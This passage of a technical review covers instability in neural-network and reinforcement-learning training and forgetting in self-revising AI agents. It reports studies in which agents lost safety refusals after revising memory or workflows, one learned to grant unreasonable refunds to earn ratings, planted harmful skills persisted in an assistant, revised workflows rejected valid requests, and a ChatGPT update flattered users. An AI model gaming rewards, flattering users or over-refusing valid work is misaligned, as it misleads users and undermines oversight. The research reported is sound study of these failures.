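If the weights are updated one at a time, with the slope recalculated before each update, the output reaches 1.93 after one pass through the ten weights and then approaches 2. Near a minimum, this kind of training is stable only if the step size times the curvature of the loss is below 2. The loss curves ten times as sharply when all the weights move together as when one moves alone, so the product is 3.5 when all ten move and 0.35 when only one does.

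As in the earlier three-component example, no single change produces this instability, and making the changes one at a time avoids it. But overshooting is one of the oldest known problems in optimization, and a smaller step prevents it. The step-size limit is about 0.057 for ten weights and 0.005 for a hundred.

Depth and step size also affect stability in practice. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes large models of molecules whose loss suddenly jumped during training and did not recover. This never happened in models with fewer than ten layers, and it appeared more likely in deeper ones. A much lower learning rate (the step size) prevented the jumps but slowed training and left a higher final loss.

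### Three ingredients that can diverge together

Small steps are no protection when the target of training moves with the weights. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm often has to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from there. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call three common ingredients of these algorithms the "deadly triad":

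- **Function approximation:** one formula with shared weights estimates the value of every state, so correcting one estimate alters others.
- **Bootstrapping:** the target for one state's value includes the algorithm's own estimate for the next state.
- **Off-policy data:** states appear in the training data in different proportions from those that the policy would produce.

In a two-state example from 1997, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain, state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The formula estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w, which is exactly right when w is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, an update from state 1 gives

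w ← w + 0.1(0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w.

Each update moves the estimate for state 1 towards a target almost twice as large, but it also raises the target. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which uses the same two states and discount factor, calls the correct answer a "repelling equilibrium".

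Each update from state 2 moves w back towards zero, but only multiplies it by 0.996, so it takes 24 of them to cancel one update from state 1. An agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in state 2 and collect more than enough of these updates. Data with equal numbers of each state would not contain enough, and w would diverge for any discount factor above about 5/6.

Removing any one ingredient fixes the example:

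| Ingredient removed | Result in the example | More general result |
|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | State 1's estimate settles at 0.99 times state 2's | Separate estimates for each state do not diverge |
| Bootstrapping | The target is the actual reward, zero, so w shrinks by 10% per update | Training follows the slope of a fixed loss, so small enough steps are stable |
| Off-policy data | Updates from state 2 outweigh those from state 1 | Linear formulas converge, but nonlinear ones can diverge |

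*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the guarantee for linear formulas. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that on-policy learning can also diverge, so two of the ingredients are sometimes enough for divergence. The overview traces the problem to bootstrapping, which typically does not minimize a fixed objective. In ordinary training, by contrast, a small enough step down the slope lowers the loss.

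Updating the weights and the target in turn does not solve the problem either. Many algorithms calculate the target from a frozen copy of the weights, called a target network, and refresh the copy occasionally. In the example, w then settles at 1.98 times its old value before each refresh. Refreshing after every 100 updates slows the growth from 11,500-fold to 1.98-fold per 100 updates, but w still diverges. The triad therefore fails the second test, because sequential updates lead to the same failure. It also fails the third, because researchers have known about it since the 1990s. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) presents algorithms that use a target network and converge for linear formulas.

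Van Hasselt and colleagues also examined how dangerous the combination is in practice. They trained game-playing networks with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards were at most 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Many runs produced estimates above 100, and some estimates passed a million before returning to plausible levels, but none grew without limit. For Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the share of runs with impossible estimates depended on all three ingredients:

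| Ingredient | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping: after ten steps of real rewards, or after one | 21% | 94% |
| Off-policy data: records replayed evenly, or mostly surprising ones | 52% | 77% |
| Function approximation: small network, or larger network | 53% | 67% |

The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can distinguish states better. The percentages average over all the other settings, so they measure each ingredient's effect but not how the ingredients interact. Agents also tended to play worse in runs with impossible estimates. A version of Q-learning that combined a target network with a correction for overestimation produced such estimates in only about 10% of runs, so a combination that can diverge in theory may still be usable in practice with the right safeguards.

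### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. The best-known case is PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, reports that PaLM's engineers saw about 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to weights saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the engineers tried the same batches on weights from other points in training, the spikes did not recur. A spike therefore seemed to need both a particular batch and a particular state of the weights.

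More recent experiments suggest that a batch only triggers a spike. The underlying weakness seems to lie in the weights or in the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the slopes of the loss to update the weights, and to persist until some batch exposes it. Chen and colleagues produced spikes in small models by using very high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring an earlier state of the optimizer only postponed the next spike. For the model's worst prediction during one spike, replacing a single word of the context with a comma cut the loss from 610 to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well.

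Chen and colleagues also identified a cause of a more damaging failure, in which training looks healthy for a long time and then deteriorates irreversibly. This failure requires two conditions. One is the use of Adam, the usual optimizer, which gives each weight its own step size. A model's final layer assigns a score to every possible next token, and Adam lets the average of these scores drift. The drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

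The other cause is rounding. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.2 and 2.2, so the second is 2.7 times as likely as the first. If both scores drift up by 300, BF16 rounds both to 302, and the tokens become equally likely.

Models with 28 million parameters diverged when the final layer used both Adam and BF16. With 32-bit arithmetic in that layer, the scores still drifted, but all five runs stayed stable. With a simpler optimizer in place of Adam in that layer, the scores didn't drift, and the runs stayed stable in BF16. Neither Adam nor BF16 alone causes the failure, but a team could adopt them one at a time, in either order, and end up with the same unstable system. Rounding error is also a familiar fault. The learning rate in these runs was far above normal, so the same mechanism may matter less in large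 models.

Some loss spikes occur because Adam adapts too slowly to changes in the slope of the loss. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared slopes, so the same slope produces a larger step after a period of small slopes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a small language model. Before each one, the average had been shrinking by about 0.1% per step, almost the fastest rate possible. After 1,000 such steps, the same slope produces a step 65% larger, which can exceed the stability limit set by the curvature of the loss. Making the average respond faster reduced the spikes.

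*COPUS* describes a similar lag after two simultaneous changes. When the system increases the batch size, it also raises the learning rate, and Adam's average takes a few steps to catch up. The resulting spikes were brief and needed no intervention. They are weak evidence that simultaneous changes cause failures that single changes cannot, because raising the learning rate alone could make the updates too large.

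Spikes are hard to predict. In *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the most similar model from its successor family, *K2-Horizon* (2026), only 52% did. Spikes also continued late into the training of that family's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, and the overall size of the gradients gave little warning. A long stable period is therefore weak evidence that a training run is safe from later spikes.

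### Collapse in reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs with copies of the same weights. The sampler generates responses quickly, and the trainer calculates updates from those responses and their rewards. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same response because they round numbers differently, or because the sampler is stale (the trainer has changed its weights since the last synchronization).

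Rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer can be enough to make a training run collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a standard sampler with one whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, using each to train a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The average training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard sampler, but rose to 0.753 with the matching one. This collapse did not require changing several components at once.

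*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains how a small mismatch between the trainer and the sampler can cause a growing error. Suppose every response gets the same reward, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives a certain word a probability of 50%, but rounding raises it to 51% in the sampler. Training on the sampler's responses moves the trainer towards 51%. If the sampler never changes, the trainer stops there. If the sampler receives the trainer's new weights, its probability rises to about 52%, the trainer moves towards that, and the error keeps growing.

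To test this, they slightly altered the sampler's weights and compared three reward schemes. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only under the scheme that gave 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When the sampler received new weights after every step, that scheme was the least stable of the three. The most stable scheme measured each reward relative to the average for the same problem, which makes some rewards negative. A team that chose its reward scheme using a fixed sampler would have picked the worst of the three for the real system.

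With rewards of 1 and 0, the altered sampler was harmless until it also began to receive updates. The trainer and the sampler already take turns, because each training step finishes before the sampler receives the new weights, so this result does not mean that simultaneous change caused the collapse.

#### Stale data

Letting the sampler fall behind saves time, because training does not have to wait for the slowest responses. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronizations. GRPO is a common training method that compares several responses to the same problem. The results were the same for models with one and three billion parameters. The table gives the number of updates before each run collapsed:

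| Updates between synchronizations | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | stable | stable | 64 | 32 |
| 16 | stable | 160 | 64 | 32 |
| 32 | 320 | 160 | 64 | 32 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product of the two settings. Starting from the top left, a team could double either setting safely, but doubling both leads to collapse. The order of the changes does not matter, and a larger increase in either setting alone also leads to collapse, so combining the changes just reaches a known limit sooner.

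The table also shows that a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. With 32 updates between synchronizations, cutting the rate from 10 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ makes the run last five times as long, but it still fails. Unstable runs can improve before they collapse, so they might pass a short test. Most combinations had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at the longest interval gave the same collapse times.

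#### Both kinds of mismatch at once

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested the two kinds of mismatch separately and together. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. One sampler used low-precision arithmetic, another kept its initial weights throughout, and a third did both.

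The researchers also compared ways to correct the mismatch. Importance sampling gives more weight to tokens that the trainer would choose more often than the sampler did. Score centering removes the general pull towards the sampler that Marek and Ryabinin identified. Training without a mismatch reached 46.5% accuracy. The last column gives the interaction, which is negative if the combination did extra damage.

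| Correction | Low precision | Stale | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | +20.1 |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% | +9.5 |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% | +6.2 |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% | −1.0 |

In the most direct test of whether the two faults make each other worse, combining them did little or no extra damage. The large positive figure in the first row is misleading, because staleness alone had already reduced accuracy almost to zero. The test had only 64 problems, so the smaller interactions could be due to chance.

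However, the best correction depends on the fault. Score centering fully restored accuracy under low precision but was worse than importance sampling under staleness. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO, which limits how far the policy moves, survived stale data but collapsed under low precision. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PPO collapsed under staleness too. They attribute the difference to the point from which PPO measures movement. Their version measured it from the trainer's weights at the start of each batch, so it ignored how far the trainer had already moved from the sampler.

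Over the 40 steps, the error from low precision stayed roughly constant, while the error from staleness grew about a hundredfold. The staleness error compounds because biased updates move the trainer further from the sampler, which biases the next updates more. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that rounding mismatch is a constant background error and recommends reducing the learning rate during training. Both findings could be right, since 40 steps may be too few for the rounding mismatch to grow.

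Averages can also hide the cause of a collapse. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, collapse often began with one or a few tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 40% and the trainer gave about 1%. On the other tokens, the two differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. Strict filtering kept responses containing such tokens out of training, while other remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps.

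Stale data are a poor argument for changing one component at a time, because the damage comes from changing either the sampler or the trainer while the other stays fixed. The two are tightly coupled because they are supposed to be identical. Li and colleagues recommend synchronizing them whenever the trainer's probabilities have moved too far from the sampler's, instead of after a set number of steps. With this rule, training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed close to training without a mismatch, while training with importance sampling alone began to drift away at step 11.

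### Reward models that learn alongside the policy

In adversarial imitation learning, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and the policy earns a reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the expert's. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the result as "A Deadlier Triad". The reward is an estimate from a network with shared weights, it changes at the same time as the policy, and it depends partly on old data. Each of these adds to the errors that already make value estimates unstable.

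Alternating updates are most likely to prevent a failure when a policy and a reward model are trained together with opposed objectives. In the simplest version of this problem, simultaneous updates diverge, while alternating updates keep circling the solution. Real reward models are more complicated, and many have extra safeguards. A fair experiment would compare a frozen reward model, one updated in alternation with the policy, and one updated simultaneously with it, all with the same amount of training.

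Even if only the simultaneous version failed, it would probably fail in a familiar way. The policy might exploit errors in the reward, as Cursor's Composer did when it issued invalid tool calls, or the two networks might keep adjusting to each other without converging, as often happens in generative adversarial networks.

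## Do memory, skills and tools interfere with one another as agents revise them?

Most of the collapses described so far involved changes to a model's weights. An agent whose weights stay fixed can also get worse at tasks it used to handle, because it keeps rewriting the prompts, memories, skills and code around the model. Several research groups measured these losses in 2025 and 2026 and found that new lessons often damage old ones within a single component. Almost nobody has tested whether revising several components together makes the damage worse.

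### From weights to text

Interference occurs when new learning makes a system worse at things it could already do. Researchers have studied its severe form in neural networks, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. If it trains on one task and then only on another, each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the second task, and nothing keeps them near values that suited the first.

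Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, calculate the damage from one small step. Suppose the weights are at a minimum for the old tasks. Let g be the slope of the loss on the new task, η the step size and H a matrix that measures how sharply the old tasks' loss curves in each direction. The step raises the old tasks' loss by about

½η²gᵀHg.

The direction of a step matters as well as its size. Suppose changing two weights by a and b raises the loss on the old task by 50a² + 0.5b². A change of 0.1 then raises that loss by 0.5 if made to the first weight and by 0.005 if made to the second. Small steps therefore give only partial protection, since many small steps in a sensitive direction still add up to a large increase in loss.

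One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The penalty slows learning if the new task needs those same weights, which illustrates the trade-off between plasticity (the ability to learn new things) and stability (the ability to retain old ones). Another remedy, rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data.

The same trade-off arises when agents revise text, even though text has no gradients. The rules in a system prompt apply to every task, including unrelated ones. A full skill library has to drop an old skill to make room for a new one. A memory store can return a lesson from the wrong kind of task. New control code runs in every session.

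### Three agents that revise themselves

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that revise different parts of a harness. All three used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights. ReasoningBank stores a lesson after each task and retrieves the most similar one before the next. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit a whole workspace containing the prompt, memory files, skill files and control code. Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on validation tasks from the current block.

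Each agent worked through a stream of tasks in blocks of 50. It learned whether each task had succeeded, but nobody told it when one block ended and another began. There were four streams:

| Stream | Blocks, in order | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about three databases | The database |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, then complete requests | Whether to ask the user for details |
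| Domain | Simulated science experiments, complete requests, database questions | The whole environment |
| Compound | Two databases, incomplete requests, complete requests | All of these in turn |

After every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on held-out tasks from every group in the stream, with eight attempts per task. Plasticity is the gain on a group by the end of its own block, compared with the starting agent. Stability is the negative sum of two losses, the average drop below the starting score before a group's block begins and the drop between the end of its block and the end of the stream. Suppose accuracy on a group starts at 50%, falls to 48% while the agent learns something else, rises to 60% in the group's own block and ends at 55%. Plasticity is then 10 points and stability is −(2 + 5), or −7.

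The averages over the four streams, in percentage points, were:

| Method | What it edits | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Retrieved memories | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | Part of the system prompt | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | The whole workspace | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a wider editable surface brings more plasticity, or at least more freedom to edit, but less stability. The difference between ReasoningBank and GEPA fits this conclusion, but the results for Meta-Harness do not. It had the widest surface but the lowest plasticity, and in the compound stream it scored below both of the others on plasticity (2.9) and stability (−4.4).

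The validation gate explains part of this. In the topic and workflow streams, it rejected at least half of the proposed edits, which left the workspace unchanged in later blocks. When the researchers removed the gate, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream. With those two figures, Meta-Harness would average −4.0, about the same as GEPA. Even without the gate, an agent that could edit everything was no less stable than one that could edit only a single section of the prompt.

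### How one lesson displaces another

The run records show how the losses happened. In the topic stream, GEPA gained 7.5 points on questions about a Formula 1 database during the first block, when rules for that database filled the whole strategy section. After two more databases, those rules made up only 40% of the section, and accuracy on the Formula 1 questions was 2 points below its starting level.

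The sharpest conflict was between two groups of requests that look alike but need opposite behaviour. The agent should ask for any detail a request leaves out, but it is penalized for unnecessary questions when the request is complete. Training on incomplete requests taught GEPA's agent to ask for clarification in 29.8% of them, up from about 5%, and raised accuracy by 15.5 points. Training on complete requests then cut that rate to 11.2% and removed 13 of those points.

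ReasoningBank lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the same requests, even though it left the old memories in place. By the end, for 52% of incomplete requests, it retrieved a lesson from a complete one. The two groups are worded so similarly that a request's closest match in the other group was as near as its closest match in its own, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. Retrieval worked much better in the domain stream, where the tasks looked different. Once a group there had lessons of its own, ReasoningBank never retrieved one from another group, and the researchers measured no forgetting.

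Lessons from earlier tasks can also hurt performance on tasks that the agent has yet to learn. After two blocks of database questions in the compound stream, the prompts written by GEPA and Meta-Harness instructed the agent to explore before answering. This lowered accuracy on incomplete requests by 6.8 points with GEPA and 4.8 points with Meta-Harness, before the agent had trained on any such requests.

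Rehearsal, which helps neural networks, did not help GEPA. When the researchers mixed all four groups of the compound stream from the start, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. Rules for every group kept competing for space in the same section of the prompt.

### Interaction, or just larger edits?

These results show that tasks interfere with each other, but not that components do. GEPA edits only one component and had the largest losses, and ReasoningBank also edits only one. The three methods differ in how they propose edits, whether they test those edits and how much text they change, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of editing more components.

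The closest thing to a combined failure came from Meta-Harness in the compound stream. The agent had written the same rule about missing details into its prompt, memory and skill files, and one accepted edit later replaced it in all three with the same instructions to act immediately. The share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked for details fell from 60.8% to 8.5%, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points. But because the edit changed all three files in the same way, this looks like one large change rather than several interacting ones.

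The researchers could have checked for an interaction by restoring the old prompt alone, the old memory and skill files alone, and both together. A better experiment would let one method edit only the prompt, only the memory, or both, with the same total amount of new text in each case.

### How much apparent forgetting is chance?

Small differences in these scores mean little. The starting agent scored 77.1% on complete requests in one stream and 79.2% in another with the same harness. The stability measure also counts only drops, so chance can only make an agent look less stable.

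*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by also testing an agent that learns nothing. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, contains 1,800 short streams of simulated trading tasks. The model and tools stay fixed, and the agent has five chances per stream to update its memories or skills. In the streams that test forgetting, the first two tasks teach the agent about one kind of market and the next three come from other kinds. The researchers test the agent on the same held-out tasks after the second and fifth updates.

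These are the results for the control and three of the nine learning methods, with losses on the benchmark's own scale:

| Method | Share of tests with a decline | Average decline when there was one | Average loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 23.6% | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 5.6 | 12.7 |

The control agent, which learned nothing, seemed to forget in almost a quarter of the tests only because the model's decisions varied from one run to the next. Lin, Liu and colleagues emphasize that a minority of streams account for most of the losses, but this is also true of the control. Of the nine methods, only SkillOpt had a higher average loss than the control. The others may have lost less because stored rules made the agent's decisions more consistent.

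The performance of SkillOpt, which caps the number of edits per step, declined slightly less often than the control's, but the declines were almost twice as large. Capping the number of edits therefore does not guarantee that losses will be small.

A low rate of forgetting is not much of an achievement if an agent has learned little. SkillX had the lowest rate of decline, but it did slightly worse than the control on tasks that differed from its training tasks. High plasticity and high stability can go together, since SkillBoost had the largest gains on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks and smaller losses than the control.

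The same researchers tested a validation gate on a simpler agent. The gate cut the share of decisions that adopted a harmful update from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share that passed over a better version from zero to 16.5%. Validation results agreed with held-out results only about 56% of the time, with or without the gate. The gate reduced harmful updates mainly because the agent accepted fewer updates overall, and the agent did not get better at identifying good ones.

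### Protecting earlier abilities

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents can keep old abilities if the update process protects those abilities. They ran separate experiments on workflows, skills, weights and memories, each comparing ordinary revision with revision that protects old abilities.

The workflow experiment used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The ordinary and protected versions both started from a workflow built for simple tasks and revised it to handle complex ones. The ordinary version kept adding checks. Each check could prevent a particular error, but together they made the agent reject unusual requests that were valid. The protected version gave the model that rewrote the workflow a reminder of the original goals, output rules and known errors to avoid.

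| Experiment | Test | Ordinary revision | Protected revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Complex customer-service tasks | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra, after geometry and number theory | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy, after biochemistry and dentistry | 29.4% | 30.5% |

The protected version merged similar skill entries before deleting any and used elastic weight consolidation for the weights. In the memory experiment, protecting memories that had proved reliable reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

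The workflow gains are the largest, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 68 simple tasks, in which case the 11-point difference is about eight tasks. The gains for skills and weights are small but appear for both models in each experiment. Because the table compares two ways of revising an agent, it shows how much the protection helped, not how much ordinary revision had destroyed.

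Protection also improved performance on the complex tasks, which the workflow was supposed to be learning. At least some of what ordinary revision added therefore harmed the agent. Removing those additions helps with both old and new tasks, so there is no trade-off between them.

### When revision makes an agent less safe

An agent can also become less cautious as it revises itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-revision that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

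In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software tasks and stored the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps a different agent used to solve programming problems.

| Component revised | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmful requests carried out, before | After |
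|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved workflow looked harmless, but when it combined its three independently generated answers, the final step favoured the most detailed one. For a harmful request, that was often the most dangerous answer.

Models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe on every test in the main comparison. Shao and colleagues repeated this training with two small models, measuring safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. Memory could make safety fall much more suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by the sixtieth conversation.

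In the tool experiment, agents did two similar tasks in a row. They could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered more. Eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could still identify patients.

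When a sound tool becomes dangerous in a new setting, the failure resembles the combined failures we are looking for, but the second change is to the task rather than to another component. The other results fail the first test for a new kind of failure, because changing one component was enough to produce them.

### Has anyone changed several components together?

Shao and colleagues define a self-revising agent with a formula that lets the model, memory, tools and workflow change in the same update, but their main experiments change only one of the four at a time. Yu and colleagues also describe agents that modify all four at once, but their experiments test each separately. EvoPathBench holds the model and tools fixed. Of the agents described here, only Meta-Harness could revise its prompt, memory, skills and code in the same run, and the researchers did not separate the effects of those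 revisions. The experiments that trained weights while revising a harness changed two components, but they measured task success, not safety.

The losses from separate experiments cannot be added together. Memory cut one agent's refusals by 45 points and a new workflow cut another's by 31, but the two agents used different models and started from very different levels. Measuring the combined effect would require testing the same agent with neither change, with each alone, and with both. The combined loss would be smaller than the sum if the memory and the workflow removed some of the same refusals. It might be larger if the memory made all three draft answers harmful, because the final step would then have no safe answer to choose.

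Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, make the strongest claims about how problems in one component amplify problems in others. They describe a loop in which corrupted memory distorts the training data, the trained model becomes worse at spotting corruption, and more corrupted data gets through. They list seven such effects, argue that these reinforce each other, and conclude that securing each component separately will not be enough.

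Their evidence comes from two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes regularly reviews its conversations and turns them into new skills, which are code files it can run later. OpenClaw stores what it learns as plain data and waits for the user's approval before adding a capability. The researchers tried to plant 40 kinds of harmful content in each. All 40 persisted in Hermes when they entered through its automatic review. A second route included a security scan, which stopped only one of the 40. OpenClaw held all 40 for approval.

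This is good evidence that an assistant should not be able to install its own code unchecked, but it is weak evidence for amplification because the two assistants differ in what triggers learning, what form the lessons take, whether anything scans them and whether a person has to approve them. The approval step alone could explain OpenClaw's perfect result, which also depends on users rejecting harmful proposals.

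Lin, Deng and colleagues also call two features of Hermes "multiplicative" amplifiers: it tends to act without asking, and it keeps what it learns indefinitely. Two factors multiply if each raises the rate of harm by the same ratio whether or not the other is present. Testing this would require versions of Hermes without one or both features, but the study tested only the version with both. Comparing Hermes with OpenClaw doesn't separate the two features, because OpenClaw also keeps what it learns indefinitely. And because the rate of harm is 100% for one assistant and zero for the other, the comparison can't show whether a further factor adds to the harm or multiplies it.

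The loop through training remains plausible, but these experiments could not have produced it because both assistants used GPT-5 with fixed weights. Only one of the 40 attacks relied on combining skills that looked harmless individually, and it was the one the scan stopped.

### Reminders, smaller edits and separate storage

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of the problems they found. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to the last step of the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%. All three helped, but none brought the agent back to its original level.

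Other systems limit how much an agent can change at once. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns which skills to use when deciding what to remember. The system alternates between learning to choose skills and revising them. After every 100 training steps, a second model reviews the hardest failures and makes at most three edits to the skills. The system keeps a snapshot of the best set so far and returns to it if an update lowers performance.

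These are sensible precautions. MemSkill outperformed other memory systems, but that result reflects the whole design, so it is not evidence that the cap or the snapshots prevent interference. Snapshots also protect only the abilities the system measures. If the training tasks no longer require an old skill, performance can look stable while that skill disappears.

There is more direct evidence for keeping unrelated lessons apart. ReasoningBank had no measured forgetting when its groups of tasks were easy to distinguish. Neither did GEPA in the domain stream, where it added new sections to the prompt and kept the old ones word for word. That was partly luck, because in the compound stream the same method condensed seven sections on databases into one and lost what it had gained on the Formula 1 questions. *HarnessX* separated tasks deliberately by sending different ones to different harnesses.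 All these approaches depend on recognizing the kind of task, which is what failed with the complete and incomplete requests.

### Can an agent undo its own edits?

A developer who cannot prevent a bad edit may still be able to reverse it, but an edit can destroy the information needed to undo it. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings no longer show that the limit was 30. Before making the change, the agent has to record whether the setting existed and, if it did, its value.

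Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, asked a language model to make 600 edits to a simulated harness and to write a procedure for undoing each one. They then ran each edit and its undo procedure from many different starting states and checked whether the harness returned to where it had been. Of the 478 edits that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) failed this check. The failures depended heavily on what the model had edited:

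| Part of the harness | Successful edits | Undo procedure failed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| Event listeners | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 (52%) |
| Tools | 85 | 47 (55%) |
| Files and other resources | 61 | 35 (57%) |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 (99%) |

Event listeners are code that runs when a specific event occurs, and middleware is code that processes requests passing through the harness. Edits to several parts at once were about as hard to undo as edits to tools or files alone, so the kind of component mattered more than how many were edited.

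Most failures occurred because the model could use only a fixed set of undo commands, and the original set could not restore such things as the order of middleware. With a larger set of commands and up to four attempts, the model repaired 180 of the 197 procedures without changing the edits.

The order of edits matters more when a developer wants to undo an old one and keep a newer one. In 300 further tasks, the researchers made two edits in sequence and then tried to reverse only the first. The table shows how often each method succeeded:

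| Method | Second edit in a different part | Second edit in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only what the first edit changed | 300 | 159 |
| Run the model's undo procedure | 243 | 131 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it also erased the second edit. The smaller snapshot worked best in both cases, and the model's procedures never succeeded where the snapshot failed. But the snapshot worked only about half the time when the two edits had changed different items in the same part. A developer who wants to reverse an early edit to a part of the harness that has since been edited again may have to undo the later edits first and then reapply them.

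Sah and colleagues tested only whether undoing an edit restored the stored state of the harness. Doing so cannot recall a message the agent has already sent or restore the weights of a model that has since trained under the edited harness.

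## Product updates that failed after several changes

Most of the experiments described so far used small models or simulated tasks. Failed updates to commercial products involve much larger models and millions of users, and companies often attribute the failures to several changes made close together. But a company with a broken product needs to fix it quickly, and can do so without testing all the combinations of changes needed to measure an interaction. It is therefore usually unclear from published accounts whether the changes made each other worse or just happened to overlap.

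### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

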